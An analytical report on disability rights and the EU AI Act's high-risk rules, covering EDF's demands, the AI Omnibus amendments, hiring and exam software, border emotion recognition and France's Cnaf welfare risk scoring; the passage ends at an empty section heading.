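# Kave Noori on disability rights and high-risk AI under the EU AI Act

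## What Noori and EDF asked for, and what the AI Act classifies as high-risk

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI) and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a short list of AI uses, sets strict duties for a longer list of "high-risk" uses, and imposes few or no duties on most other systems. The high-risk list matters to persons with disabilities because it covers decisions about jobs, school places, benefits and health insurance, areas where they faced discrimination long before software was involved.

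The European Disability Forum (EDF) is the umbrella body for organisations of persons with disabilities in Europe. Kave Noori has been its AI policy officer since January 2023, according to his conference biography, CPDP's *Kave Noori*. He lobbies on the AI Act and helps EDF's member organisations understand it. EDF had already adopted its first position on the Act in November 2021. Noori wrote the toolkits on the Act that EDF published in 2024 and 2025 and prepared its 2026 briefing on the amendments.

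### Banned uses and high-risk uses

*A guide to monitor implementation in your country* (Noori, 2025), the current toolkit for EDF's members, describes the AI Act's four levels of risk. Article 5 bans certain practices, including some kinds of social scoring and AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to disability. High-risk systems are legal but must meet strict requirements. Transparency rules apply to chatbots and deepfakes, and can also apply to high-risk systems. Almost no requirements apply to spam filters and video games. General-purpose models have their own rules and can fall into any of these levels depending on how people use them.

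Nobody may sell or use a banned system in the EU, and a company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A provider, the organisation that develops a system and markets it under its own name, can still sell a high-risk system once it has checked the data, documented how the system works and made human oversight possible. A deployer, an organisation that uses the system, such as an employer or a benefits agency, has lighter duties. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of turnover.

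Under the AI Act, employers and schools may not use AI to infer from someone's face or voice that they are sad or angry, except for medical or safety reasons. In most other settings, emotion recognition is high-risk, so the Act sets conditions on it instead of banning it. Classifying a system as high-risk does not authorise anyone to use it. Noori compares the Act to a product safety law, since police who want to use facial recognition still need another law that authorises it.

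*High-risk AI systems*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. AI inside a regulated product, such as a toy or a medical device, can qualify through Annex I, a list of EU product laws. To qualify through Annex III, a stand-alone system must fall within one of eight areas and serve one of the purposes listed for that area. Software that draws up a school timetable is used in education but serves none of the purposes listed for education, so it is not high-risk.

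The table compares the final wording of the most relevant entries, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, with the draft the European Commission proposed in April 2021.

| Entry in Annex III | Purposes in the final text | Position in the 2021 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Education (point 3) | Access, admission or assignment to institutions at all levels; evaluation of learning outcomes; assessment of the level of education a person will receive or can access; "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests" | Access and student assessment present; level of education and exam monitoring absent |
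| Employment (point 4) | Recruitment or selection, in particular targeted job advertisements, filtering of applications and evaluation of candidates; decisions on terms of work, promotion or termination; allocation of tasks by behaviour or traits; monitoring of performance and behaviour | Present in substance |
| Public benefits and health care (point 5(a)) | Evaluation, by or for public authorities, of eligibility for "essential public assistance benefits and services, including healthcare services"; decisions to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them | Benefits and services present; no mention of health care |
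| Insurance (point 5(c)) | "Risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons" in life and health insurance | Absent |
| Emergencies (point 5(d)) | Evaluation and classification of emergency calls; dispatch of police, fire and medical services, or priority in dispatch; "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" | Dispatch present; call classification and patient triage absent |
| Migration, asylum and borders (point 7) | Polygraphs and similar tools; assessment of a security, irregular migration or health risk that a person poses; help with examining asylum, visa and residence applications; identification of people, except verification of travel documents | First three present; identification absent; checks on the authenticity of travel documents present, later removed |

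Several of these entries are narrower than their headings suggest. The reference to health care in point 5(a) concerns eligibility for public services, so diagnostic software becomes high-risk, if at all, as a medical device under Annex I. The insurance entry does not cover claims handling, or car, home or travel insurance. According to the European Commission's help desk for the Act, a system that evaluates who is eligible for a preventive screening is high-risk under point 5(a), even if the authority only uses it to send out invitations. A system that identifies people who need preventive care is not high-risk, provided nobody uses the output to prioritise or exclude people or otherwise influence their access. That condition is important because a list of people in need is an obvious basis for setting priorities.

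### Bans, not a longer list

The European Disability Forum's (EDF) main demand on Annex III was to move most of it to the list of bans. In its *Position Paper on the European Commission Proposal for Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), EDF welcomed the Commission's draft but asked legislators to prohibit AI that determines access to education, employment, essential private services, and public services and benefits. It also wanted bans on biometric identification and categorisation, and on most uses in policing and migration. EDF would have kept emergency dispatch, the detection of deepfakes and the evaluation of evidence by police as high-risk uses. In migration, it exempted checks on travel documents and help with examining applications from the ban. Polygraphs at the border and risk scores for individual migrants, including "health risk" scores, would have become illegal.

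EDF gave several reasons. Persons with disabilities already faced a disproportionate risk of discrimination in all these areas. Job applicants often would not know that an algorithm had assessed them, which would make the EU's employment equality directive very hard to enforce. Outside employment, the EU had no comprehensive equality law covering disability. The draft also let most providers certify their own high-risk systems, but EDF wanted outside assessors to do this.

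Only part of this is an argument for a ban. If the problem is that applicants cannot find out about an algorithm, a duty to tell them is a smaller remedy. The final Act includes such a duty and a right to an explanation of some decisions. An argument for a ban also has to claim that some uses are wrong even when the system is accurate and free of bias. Noori makes this claim in the 2025 toolkit. It is the strongest argument for EDF's position but also the least developed, because he does not say there which uses he means.

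The board repeated the demand on 1 April 2023, three months after Noori joined, in the European Disability Forum's *Resolution on the EU Artificial intelligence Act* (2023). The resolution kept the earlier exceptions and added health care provision to the uses EDF wanted banned. In October 2023, EDF still wrote in an explainer on the Act that most high-risk uses should ideally be forbidden. The legislators banned emotion recognition at work and in education, a narrower ban than EDF had asked for. They left hiring, admissions, benefits and migration on the high-risk list, where the Commission had put them.

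The draft did not list insurance and health in their present form. The Council of the European Union (2021), which represents the member states, was already redrafting Annexes I to III in late 2021, and Parliament adopted its own version in June 2023. EDF did not ask in either of its two texts for insurance, health care or patient triage to be added as a high-risk entry. The 2023 resolution mentions insurance only in its preamble, in a list of sectors that use AI. EDF may have supported the additions in meetings or joint letters, but its published demands give no reason to credit it with them.

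### How a listed system can escape

The Commission's draft treated every system on the Annex III list as high-risk. During the negotiations, legislators considered letting providers exempt their own systems. In September 2023 more than 100 civil society organisations called this a major loophole, as EDF reported in its October 2023 explainer. They feared that a company selling recruitment or policing software would decide whether its product endangered human rights, with no authority approving the decision. They asked legislators to return to the Commission's text.

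The legislators kept the exemption and put conditions on it. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must also fit at least one of four descriptions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a human has already done.
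- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It prepares material for an assessment that someone will make later.

This exemption never applies to systems that profile people. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, behaviour or performance at work. So a tool that sorts job applications by date of arrival can be exempt from the high-risk rules, but one that ranks applicants by predicted suitability cannot. The exemption is therefore much narrower than the organisations feared. The European Disability Forum's *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026), which Noori prepared, gives "sorting applications" as an example of a preparatory task but leaves out the profiling exception, so a reader could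 easily conclude that most recruitment software can be exempt.

Still, the provider is the first to judge whether its system is high-risk, as the civil society groups had warned. It must document its reasoning before selling the system and show the documentation to the authorities on request. A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, can later re-examine the classification.

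The Act required guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026. The European Commission produced its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) in May, and the final wording may differ. According to a summary on the legal site datenrecht.ch, the draft treats human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system falls under Annex III. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so an agency cannot cite that oversight to argue that its system is not high-risk. Human involvement may still count when a provider invokes Article 6(3).

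### The AI Omnibus

By then the EU was amending the Act. The Commission proposed the amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, in November 2025. Parliament and Council agreed on a text in May 2026, and it took effect on 27 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

One dispute concerned providers that use Article 6(3) to exempt their own systems from the high-risk classification. Under the 2024 Act, they must still enter these systems in a public EU database. The Commission proposed dropping this duty. EDF published an appeal against this in February 2026, which is listed on its project page, *Disability Inclusive Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The law firm Cooley reports that Parliament and Council rejected the proposal and simplified the registration instead. Providers no longer have to give a short summary of why they consider a system not high-risk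 or list the member states where it is available, but they must still state which of the four descriptions they rely on.

EDF's briefing calls the result a weaker but still important layer of transparency, which seems fair. The missing country list may hurt EDF's members more than the missing summary, because Noori's toolkit advises them to search the database for systems used in their own country.

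The larger change was delay. The main duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. (The 2025 toolkit is inconsistent on the original dates: its timeline puts all the high-risk duties in August 2027, while other passages correctly give August 2026.)

The high-risk duties apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. New copies of an existing model also count as already on the market. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely if it is not significantly redesigned. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Cooley presents 2030 as a new deadline for public-sector systems in general, but the Act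 sets it in the paragraph on systems already on the market, and the 2024 version contained the same date. EDF's briefing does not discuss the exemption for existing systems, which may matter more to job applicants than the sixteen-month delay.

Parliament and Council justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards, which tell providers how to comply, were late, as were official guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules. They argued that applying the duties on time would have raised costs and put the rules' effectiveness at risk. EDF objects that high-risk systems meanwhile continue to shape decisions about jobs, benefits and education without the full protection the Act promised. It refers its readers to *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by the European digital rights network EDRi. The analysis goes further, arguing that the Commission should never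 have proposed the package.

EDF is right that waiting does harm, but its briefing offers no solution to the missing standards. A provider can comply without a harmonised standard, though it must then work out for itself what "accurate" or "free of bias" requires, and the authority that would check its answer does not yet exist. In the meantime, the Act's original bans, in force since February 2025, still apply, as do data protection law and the employment equality directive, which never depended on the Act.

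The Omnibus also changed how equality bodies obtain documents on high-risk systems. Previously they could demand them directly from the provider or deployer. Under the amended Act they must ask the market surveillance authority, which has to obtain the documents without undue delay. EDF fears that an overstretched technical regulator will slow or filter these requests. Equality bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws, so the damage will vary from country to country. Another amendment requires organisations only to support their staff's understanding of AI, where previously they had to ensure it. EDF gives the example of a benefits official with little experience of disability who does not feel confident enough to question an AI system's recommendation. A separate rule widened the use of sensitive data for bias testing.

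### The accessibility duty

EDF's clearest success is Article 16(l), which requires providers to make high-risk systems accessible to persons with disabilities, in line with the Web Accessibility Directive and the European Accessibility Act. Providers can show that they comply by following European standards such as EN 301 549, which covers information technology.

The Commission's draft left accessibility to voluntary codes of conduct. In 2021 EDF publicly asked for a binding duty on all AI systems, whatever their risk. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Kave Noori and Marine Uldry from the European Disability Forum*, Noori and Uldry describe persuading Parliament's lead negotiators to insert a duty for high-risk systems about three days before a vote, through "hard work and some miracles". The claim that EDF caused the change is its own, but the sequence of events supports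 it. Parliament adopted the duty, and it remained after negotiations with the member states. In March 2024 EDF welcomed the outcome as a partial victory in *AI Act agreement*.

The victory was partial because the duty covers only high-risk systems. Noori objects that a system with little risk for most people can be dangerous for someone with a disability. He points out that voice assistants, speech generators and image description tools, which many persons with disabilities rely on, mostly fall outside the high-risk list. These tools have to be accessible only where one of the two older directives already covers them. The 2021 position paper gave the example of a person who cannot read the instructions and so may not know how to stop a malfunctioning device.

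The Omnibus also postponed the duty in Article 16(l), so it will not apply to Annex III systems before December 2027. A provider that exempts its system under Article 6(3) avoids this duty along with the others.

### Fixed categories and the harms they miss

Noori's objection to the limits of the accessibility duty is part of a wider criticism of the Act's design. In the toolkit, he takes up an argument from EDF's allies in the digital rights movement, who wanted a law based on rights instead of risks. He argues that politicians set the risk categories and that these categories miss two kinds of harm.

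Cumulative harm results from many small acts of discrimination. A disabled worker may face biased hiring, poor workplace adjustments and few chances of promotion, and end up in long-term unemployment even though none of these was decisive alone. Intersectional discrimination is based on a combination of several parts of a person's identity. Noori's example is a racialised woman with a disability whose employer passes her over for promotion or pays her less, in ways that examining race, sex and disability separately would not reveal.

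The criticism about cumulative harm is reasonable because the Act examines systems one by one. Ten employers might use ten recruitment tools, each with a small, tolerable error rate for disabled applicants. If all ten tools rejected the same person, no single provider would have caused that person's unemployment. But much of what Noori describes, such as poor workplace adjustments, would happen without any AI. Equality law needs to address those problems, because reclassifying software would not. Intersectional discrimination is less of a problem for the risk categories, because a provider can test how its system treats combinations of groups if it has enough data on them. Whether the Act requires this depends on the rules for bias testing, not on the system's Annex III category.

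A law based on risk also has serious arguments in its favour. According to EDF's explainer, the Commission argued that companies invest with more confidence when they know in advance which rules will apply, and a list of high-risk uses makes that possible. The list also puts the heaviest duties on systems whose mistakes can deprive someone of a job or a benefit, rather than on spam filters. Providers must meet these duties before anyone is harmed, whereas a right often helps only people who discover the violation and can afford to complain. EDF made much the same point in 2021 about job applicants who never learn that an algorithm assessed them.

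The Commission can add uses to Annex III if they pose at least as great a risk as the uses already listed. It must consider, among other factors, whether they disproportionately harm a particular group. It can only add uses within the eight existing areas, so covering most of the everyday assistive tools that worry Noori would require new legislation. He ends his criticism by saying that the Act "is what we have" and that disability organisations should make the most of it.

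## Job applications, exams and border checks

Much of EDF's case for strict rules concerns software that compares a person's face, voice or behaviour with a pattern drawn mostly from people without disabilities. Anyone who differs from the pattern gets a lower score or a warning flag. Noori and EDF give examples from hiring, education and border control. Each system could plausibly produce wrong results for a disabled person, but the evidence of how often this happens is weaker than Noori and EDF suggest.

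### Video interviews and personality tests

HireVue is a US company that sells software for job interviews without an interviewer. Applicants record their answers to a fixed list of questions. By late 2019 the software had assessed more than a million interviews, according to Brookings' *For some employment algorithms, disability discrimination by default*.

*Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019), a report from the AI Now Institute in New York, describes how the scoring worked at the time. HireVue and the employer built a model of a successful worker from examples of staff the employer had promoted or rewarded. The software analysed each applicant's speech patterns, tone of voice and facial movements, and recommended whom to invite to another interview. If few of the staff used as examples were deaf or had survived a stroke, the model would contain little about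 how such people speak and move. Deaf applicants and stroke survivors could then score badly for reasons unrelated to the job.

The European Disability Forum (EDF) wrote in 2021 that HireVue "was found to massively discriminate" against many persons with disabilities. Noori repeats the claim in his 2025 toolkit, citing the AI Now report by Whittaker and colleagues. But that report describes no test in which disabled applicants scored lower than others. It quotes the phrase "massively discriminates" from a 2018 report by Jim Fruchterman and Joan Mellea of Benetech, a US technology non-profit. Fruchterman's summary of the Benetech report, *Employment, Disabilities, and the Role of Technology* (2018), is more cautious, calling AI hiring tools "almost certainly biased" and naming a lack of data as a major obstacle. It mentions conversations with employers, vendors, researchers and disabled people,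 but no experiment. On this evidence, EDF and Noori present an informed argument as a finding.

It is also partly out of date, because HireVue announced in January 2021 that it was dropping facial analysis. Neither EDF's paper, published ten months after the announcement, nor Noori's toolkit mentions the change. Disabled applicants may still be at a disadvantage, because software that scores spoken words must first recognise them, and speech recognition works less well for people with various disabilities. In 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union and others filed a complaint against HireVue and the software company Intuit over the treatment of a Deaf applicant. In an account published by the ACLU of Florida, the applicant alleges that the people interpreting the results did not understand how Deaf people communicate.

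The evidence on other hiring tests is better. For *Screened Out* (2024), Luria, Scherer and colleagues asked 17 disabled people in the US to take up to eight simulated tests on websites where job seekers practise. Five of the seven participants with cognitive disabilities either could not finish a test of workplace judgement or scored in the bottom quarter. Only two of the seven with vision disabilities finished an arithmetic game, and they scored in the 1st and 3rd percentiles. Most blind and low-vision participants reported that their screen readers, programs that read a page aloud, could not interpret the tests, so the two arithmetic scores do not measure ability at arithmetic.

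Seventeen people are too few to represent all disabled applicants, and the practice tests may differ from those that employers buy. HireVue says it measures its platform against a recognised web accessibility standard, which is relevant to whether an applicant can use the platform but not to whether the score is fair.

Luria and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, ranked résumés lower if they listed awards or activities that suggested a disability. The experiment measured discrimination, but in résumé sorting rather than interviews, and newer models may behave differently.

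In the most recent study, *Surveilling Suitability* (2026), Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues spoke to 19 disabled job seekers in the US about AI video interviews. One participant, who has periods of "brain fog", relies on asking interviewers to clarify their questions, which is impossible in a recorded interview. Others described rehearsing their tone and gestures to hide a disability. Only nine of the 19 had taken such an interview. The researchers also told participants that HireVue analyses facial expressions, years after the company said it had stopped. The study is good evidence of what disabled applicants fear and find difficult, but it did not examine interview scores and cannot show how often applicants lose jobs as a result.

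Personality tests often measure general traits such as positivity or liveliness, and an applicant with depression or autism may score low on these even if the job does not require them. EDF wrote in 2021 that such tests disproportionately screen out people with psychosocial disabilities, and that studies have found no correlation between the traits and job performance. The second claim is too strong, because decades of research have found modest correlations for some traits, especially conscientiousness. But predictions based on a modest correlation are still wrong for many individuals, and an employer who rejects everyone below a cut-off will never learn which of them would have done the job well.

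Human interviewers discriminate too. One man with a mobility disability told Kameswaran and colleagues that interviewers had asked about his back when he wanted to discuss the job. A fair test of hiring software would compare it with interviewers like these, and none of the studies above does so.

### Why applicants can seldom prove it

A rejected applicant may not know that software was involved. Luria and colleagues point out that those who do know usually don't learn how they performed. An applicant who obtains their score still has only one result, and proving a pattern requires comparing many applicants. Whittaker and colleagues note that the employer has access to that information but no incentive to help. Disability makes the comparison especially difficult, because an employer may see very few applicants with the same speech impairment.

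EU employment equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer only after the applicant has established facts that suggest discrimination. Applicants may get some of these facts through the AI Act's right to an explanation, but the explanation will not include how other disabled people scored.

The Act treats software that evaluates job candidates as high-risk. It also bans emotion recognition in the workplace, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices extend that ban to recruitment, so software may not infer emotions from a candidate's face or voice. Noori explains that the guidelines do not count merely registering a smile, or predicting emotions from text, as emotion recognition. A tool that rates an applicant's excitement from a transcript is therefore high-risk rather than banned, while rating it from facial movements is illegal. A tool that predicts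 job performance directly from facial movements, without inferring any emotion, might also fall outside the ban.

### Exam monitoring and grading

Exam-monitoring software films students who take a test at home. It tracks signals such as gaze, movement and sound, and flags anything unusual as possible cheating, which staff may then review. A student with tics moves more than the software counts as normal. A blind student's eyes may not rest on the screen, and a student who reads the questions aloud may seem to be talking to someone.

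In his 2025 slides, *AI from the perspective of people with disabilities*, Noori says that this software flags behaviour common among disabled people. His toolkit cites an article by the Center for Democracy & Technology, the US digital rights group that also published *Screened Out*. He gives no figures for how many disabled students the software flags, or how many of them a school then punishes. Software designed to detect unusual movement will flag some people who move unusually. How much this harms them depends largely on the reviewer, but even if the reviewer dismisses the flag, the student may have had to disclose a disability to explain it.

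The Act classifies exam monitoring as high-risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, schools may track students' eyes during an online exam because this does not involve inferring emotions. Software meant to detect nervousness in a student's face would be banned.

Noori also warns about software that tries to detect AI-written text. He describes a US student whose university supported the use of Grammarly, a writing aid. After Grammarly added a language model, the university's plagiarism software flagged the student's work as AI-generated. Noori says the university suspended the student, although the headline of the article he cites refers to probation. He does not say that the student was disabled, but writing aids are particularly useful to people with dyslexia, who could face the same accusation. He recommends a legal right to appeal, which would help every student wrongly accused because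 of such software. The Act's exam entry refers to behaviour "during tests", so it may not cover these detectors when schools use them on coursework.

In 2020, the British government cancelled exams because of the pandemic. In England, the exam regulator Ofqual asked teachers to predict grades and rank their students in each subject. A statistical model then calculated how many of each grade a school should receive, based largely on its earlier results, and allocated them by rank. A strong student at a school with weak past results could lose a grade or more. After protests, the government reverted to teachers' predictions within days.

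Noori writes that many disabled students were "likely among those affected", because disability often coincides with poverty. This is plausible, but he cites no data on disabled students' grades. Some may have been better protected than their peers, because Ofqual relied more on teachers' predictions for very small classes, which are common in special schools. Under the Act, an AI system that evaluates learning outcomes is high-risk, but a statistical formula like Ofqual's might not meet the legal definition of AI.

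The European Disability Forum's (EDF's) 2021 paper has a slightly better example in Parcoursup, the French platform that assigns students to undergraduate courses. According to EDF, France's Defender of Rights was concerned that the platform adjusted grades for the prestige of a student's school and said that it dealt inadequately with disability. The example is better because a public authority had raised the issue of disability, but EDF, too, infers the harm to disabled students without measuring it.

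### Lie detectors and emotion recognition at the border

Lie detection software analyses a traveller's face during questioning. Some systems first classify the person's emotions, while others score deception directly from small facial movements. iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project that ran from 2016 to 2019, tested such software with an animated border guard that asked the questions.

Noori and EDF have better evidence on border checks than on hiring or exams. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues published a review of research on whether facial movements reveal emotions. They accept that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance. But people express the same emotion very differently across cultures and situations, and a scowl often communicates something other than an emotion. Software could therefore do better than chance on average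 and still be too unreliable to use as evidence about one traveller. In 2021 EDF said that no scientific evidence supports AI-based emotion recognition, which is a stronger claim than the passage it quoted from the review. Lie detection also depends on inferring dishonesty from emotion, and that inference is weak because a frightened asylum seeker may be telling the truth.

The review concerns people in general, but for deaf people Noori cites a 2018 study by Irene Rogan Shaffer. Signers use their faces for grammar as well as emotion. In American Sign Language, for example, lowered eyebrows mark a question that asks who, what or why. Shaffer photographed five Deaf people, five children of Deaf adults and five other hearing people. She ran some of the photographs through six emotion recognition services, which often mistook grammatical expressions for negative emotions. At a border, this mistake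 could make a deaf traveller look hostile. However, fifteen people are too few for a reliable error rate, and a border system would analyse video of someone answering questions, not posed photographs.

The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education because of the power that employers and schools have over the people they assess. An immigration officer has at least as much power over an asylum seeker, so the same reasoning supports a ban at the border. Yet the Act only classifies the technology as high-risk there, even though one of its recitals includes doubts about the science. Noori blames political compromise. Officers already judge travellers by their demeanour, and people are barely better than chance at detecting lies. This is a reason to give demeanour less weight rather than to automate the judgement, although a defender of the exception could use it to argue for automation.

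Noori advises EDF's members to campaign for government policies against AI lie detectors, because he believes the Act prevents member states from banning them by law. He may be overstating this restriction, since the Act's migration entry covers these systems only where EU or national law permits their use. A member state could presumably refuse permission. Travellers will also struggle to find out about these systems, because migration authorities register them in a confidential section of the EU database.

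### AI that helps disabled workers and students

AI also makes work and study easier for many disabled people, and EDF has never denied this. Noori lists learning materials that adapt to different students, captions for when no interpreter is available, an app that describes images to people with low vision, and planning assistants for people with autism or ADHD. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, interviewed more than 70 stakeholders for a 2023 report on AI and disability in the labour market. It found that AI could remove some barriers to work but also create new ones. A few of the people who spoke to Kameswaran and colleagues liked that AI interviews let them record their answers at home, at a convenient time.

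Most of these benefits come from tools that disabled people choose to use. An applicant cannot turn off a hiring score the way a worker can turn off faulty captions. EDF made a similar distinction in 2021, when it asked for a ban on emotion recognition by companies and public authorities but wanted individuals to be able to use it as an assistive technology. Its proposed bans on AI that decides who gets a job or a school place would not have affected captions or planning assistants. The benefits therefore support funding assistive AI but do little to justify allowing automated interviews or lie detectors.

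### What better data could fix

Noori's slides describe speech recognition as an opportunity but also a risk, because it can fail to recognise how hard-of-hearing people speak. Training it on more recordings of such speakers should help, since there is a correct transcript to learn from. Noori's toolkit describes a test by the ETICAS Foundation in which an age-estimation algorithm judged some people with Down's syndrome to be 16 years younger than they were and others 23 years older. Developers can correct these errors too, because they can find out a person's real age.

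Rare disabilities are harder to cover. Speakers on a conference panel that included Noori argued that algorithms are discriminatory by definition because they rely on statistical averages, according to the European Disability Forum's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence systems respect disability rights*. Whittaker and colleagues report that Jutta Treviranus, who was also on the panel, showed models for self-driving cars a film of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards, and all of them would have run her over. Improved models later gave the same result with greater confidence, and Treviranus attributes this to what they had learned about how wheelchairs usually move. Film of people who move backwards might well have helped, so Whittaker and colleagues go too far when they conclude that no amount of additional data can solve this problem. But developers would first have to know about such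 people, and collecting data on them can endanger their privacy.

More data cannot make it possible to tell from someone's face whether they are lying, or make liveliness relevant to a job that does not require it. It also cannot fix a hiring tool that marks down gaps in employment, another of EDF's examples, because a gap may be recorded accurately but caused by illness. Some problems need a change of design instead. An employer can replace an arithmetic game with questions that work with a screen reader, and a school can turn off movement tracking for a student with tics.

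## Benefits, health care and insurance

Welfare agencies cannot inspect every household, so many use software to decide whom to check. Noori argues in his 2025 toolkit that this works against disabled people, because governments look for anomalies in benefit records and disabled people "stand out in statistics", so officials scrutinise them more often. *Building A Disability-Inclusive AI Ecosystem* (Aboulafia and Claypool, 2025) makes a similar argument about the US, but its examples are unusual gaits, voices and eye movements. In benefit records, the anomaly is more likely to be that someone combines several benefits, has a guardian or moves in and out of work as their health changes.

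Noori describes software that flags whatever differs from the norm. The French system, the best-documented in the EU, instead flags households that resemble those the benefits agency has overpaid. Either method can disadvantage disabled people without anyone intending it.

### How the French risk score works

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf) runs France's family benefits system, which also pays housing, minimum income and disability benefits. Cnaf has scored recipients since 2010 and now scores more than 13 million households. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Le Monde obtained the source code of older versions under freedom-of-information law. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* explains the version Cnaf used from 2014 to 2020.

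Cnaf trains the model on households it has checked at random. Logistic regression, a statistical method, estimates which characteristics go with large overpayments, which Cnaf currently defines as more than €600 over six months. The 2014 version had 33 variables, and each possible value added or subtracted up to 0.89 points. The software adds up the points to get a raw score, x, and converts it into a risk score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−x), so a raw score of 0 becomes a risk score of 0.5.

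Low income, divorce, older children and disability benefits raised the score, while a high income lowered it sharply. More recipients of a disability benefit will be overpaid if its rules are complicated or their circumstances change often. The model then adds points for everyone on that benefit, including those who are paid correctly.

Lighthouse Reports used a risk score of 0.6 as an approximate threshold because 89% of the people flagged scored at least that high. A risk score of 0.6 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.41. A claimant with a risk score of 0.52 has a raw score only about a third of a point lower, and could cross the threshold because their last email to the agency was three or four months old. If the email were five months old, the score would fall again.

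A person who works and receives disability benefits had an average score of 0.66, against 0.33 for a family with a stable income. Noori's toolkit misreports this when it suggests that either disability or employment alone may put someone over the threshold. The journalists calculated the 0.66 by finding the lowest and highest possible scores for this profile and averaging the curve between them, not by averaging real people's scores. Some of the combinations may be rare or impossible.

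A score above 0.6 does not guarantee a check. Local offices checked 28% of people with scores between 0.6 and 0.7 within a year, and 63% of those above 0.9, according to Cnaf figures in *Mémoire en réplique*, a December 2025 court brief by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and its allies. The group objects that these figures mix different kinds of checks and ignore differences between local offices.

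### Whom Cnaf checks

Cnaf's own statistics department provided better evidence in an October 2025 study of the version in use until January 2026. La Quadrature du Net quotes the study in the same brief.

| Households | Share of all recipients, 2024 | Share of the highest 5% of scores | Share of checks triggered by the score, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving the allowance for a disabled child | 3.1% | 5.1% | 5.9% |
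| With three or more children | 11% | 19% | 24% |
| Single parents | 16% | 43% | 49% |
| Receiving the minimum income benefit (RSA) | 13% | 49% | 51% |

Families with a disabled child thus account for almost twice their proportional share of these checks. This supports Noori's conclusion, although the disparity is much larger for single parents and people on the minimum income. Family size or poverty, rather than disability, may also explain part of the disparity for families with a disabled child. The brief gives no figure for the adult disability allowance.

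During a check, inspectors may visit unannounced, question neighbours, go through bank records and count toothbrushes to work out how many people live in a home. Of the households checked because of their score since 2019, 35% had to repay something, compared with roughly 15% in random checks from 2016 and 2017. In 17% of the checks triggered by the score, Cnaf found that it owed the household money. Lighthouse Reports could not obtain results by group, so it could not test whether disabled people with correct payments face more checks than others with correct payments.

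Cnaf's use of a random training sample counts in its favour. A model trained on inspectors' past suspicions would reproduce their prejudices, but this one probably reflects real differences in how often households are overpaid. That makes the dispute harder to settle, because better data would not necessarily remove the disparity.

### The French court case

In October 2024, 15 organisations, including Amnesty International France and the disability organisation APF France handicap, took Cnaf to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. They argue, among other things, that the score breaches the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and discriminates indirectly, meaning that a seemingly neutral method disadvantages protected groups without sufficient justification.

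The GDPR restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision. The applicants argue that this is also true of Cnaf's score. Cnaf replies that an inspector decides whether to open a check. But according to minutes of its ethics committee, quoted in La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), inspectors check almost all the files in the top 1% of scores, so the inspector's decision makes little practical difference for those households.

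On discrimination, Cnaf argues that the score inevitably selects more low-income households, and that random checks would put different pressure on other groups. It also disputes that its own study is reliable. France's Defender of Rights told the court in October 2025 that Cnaf had not shown that the extra checks on protected groups were necessary and appropriate.

The applicants' best argument is that the state wrote the complicated rules, so claimants should not face more inspections because of the mistakes those rules cause. As alternatives, they propose random checks or criteria based on known fraud schemes. Random checks would spread inspections more evenly but would probably find fewer overpayments per visit. How much efficiency a welfare agency should give up for equal treatment is as much a political question as a legal one. Minutes published by Cnaf show that its ethics committee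 expected a debate about random checks.

Cnaf replaced the model in January 2026 and published the new source code. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) explains that it left out nationality, gender, address and behaviour such as logging in or contacting the agency. The list of variables names no disability benefit, but it includes the average amount of benefits a household receives. Amounts above €200 a month raise the score, and a disabled adult who lives mainly on benefits could easily exceed that. The list also includes having a guardian, but La Quadrature du Net does not mention this among the factors that raise the score. The group, citing Cnaf's study, says families with a disabled child are still over-represented under the new model.

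Cnaf also stresses that the score accounted for less than 1% of its 31.5 million checks in 2024. Most of those checks were automatic data comparisons. Lighthouse Reports found that the score had triggered nearly seven in ten of the most intrusive investigations. Both figures can be right, but the second is a better guide to what a high score means for a claimant.

Ten more organisations joined the case, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). As of January 2026, the court had not ruled, but the written phase was about to close and the group expected a hearing in the spring. The court may have ruled since.

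### Denmark, Serbia and the UK

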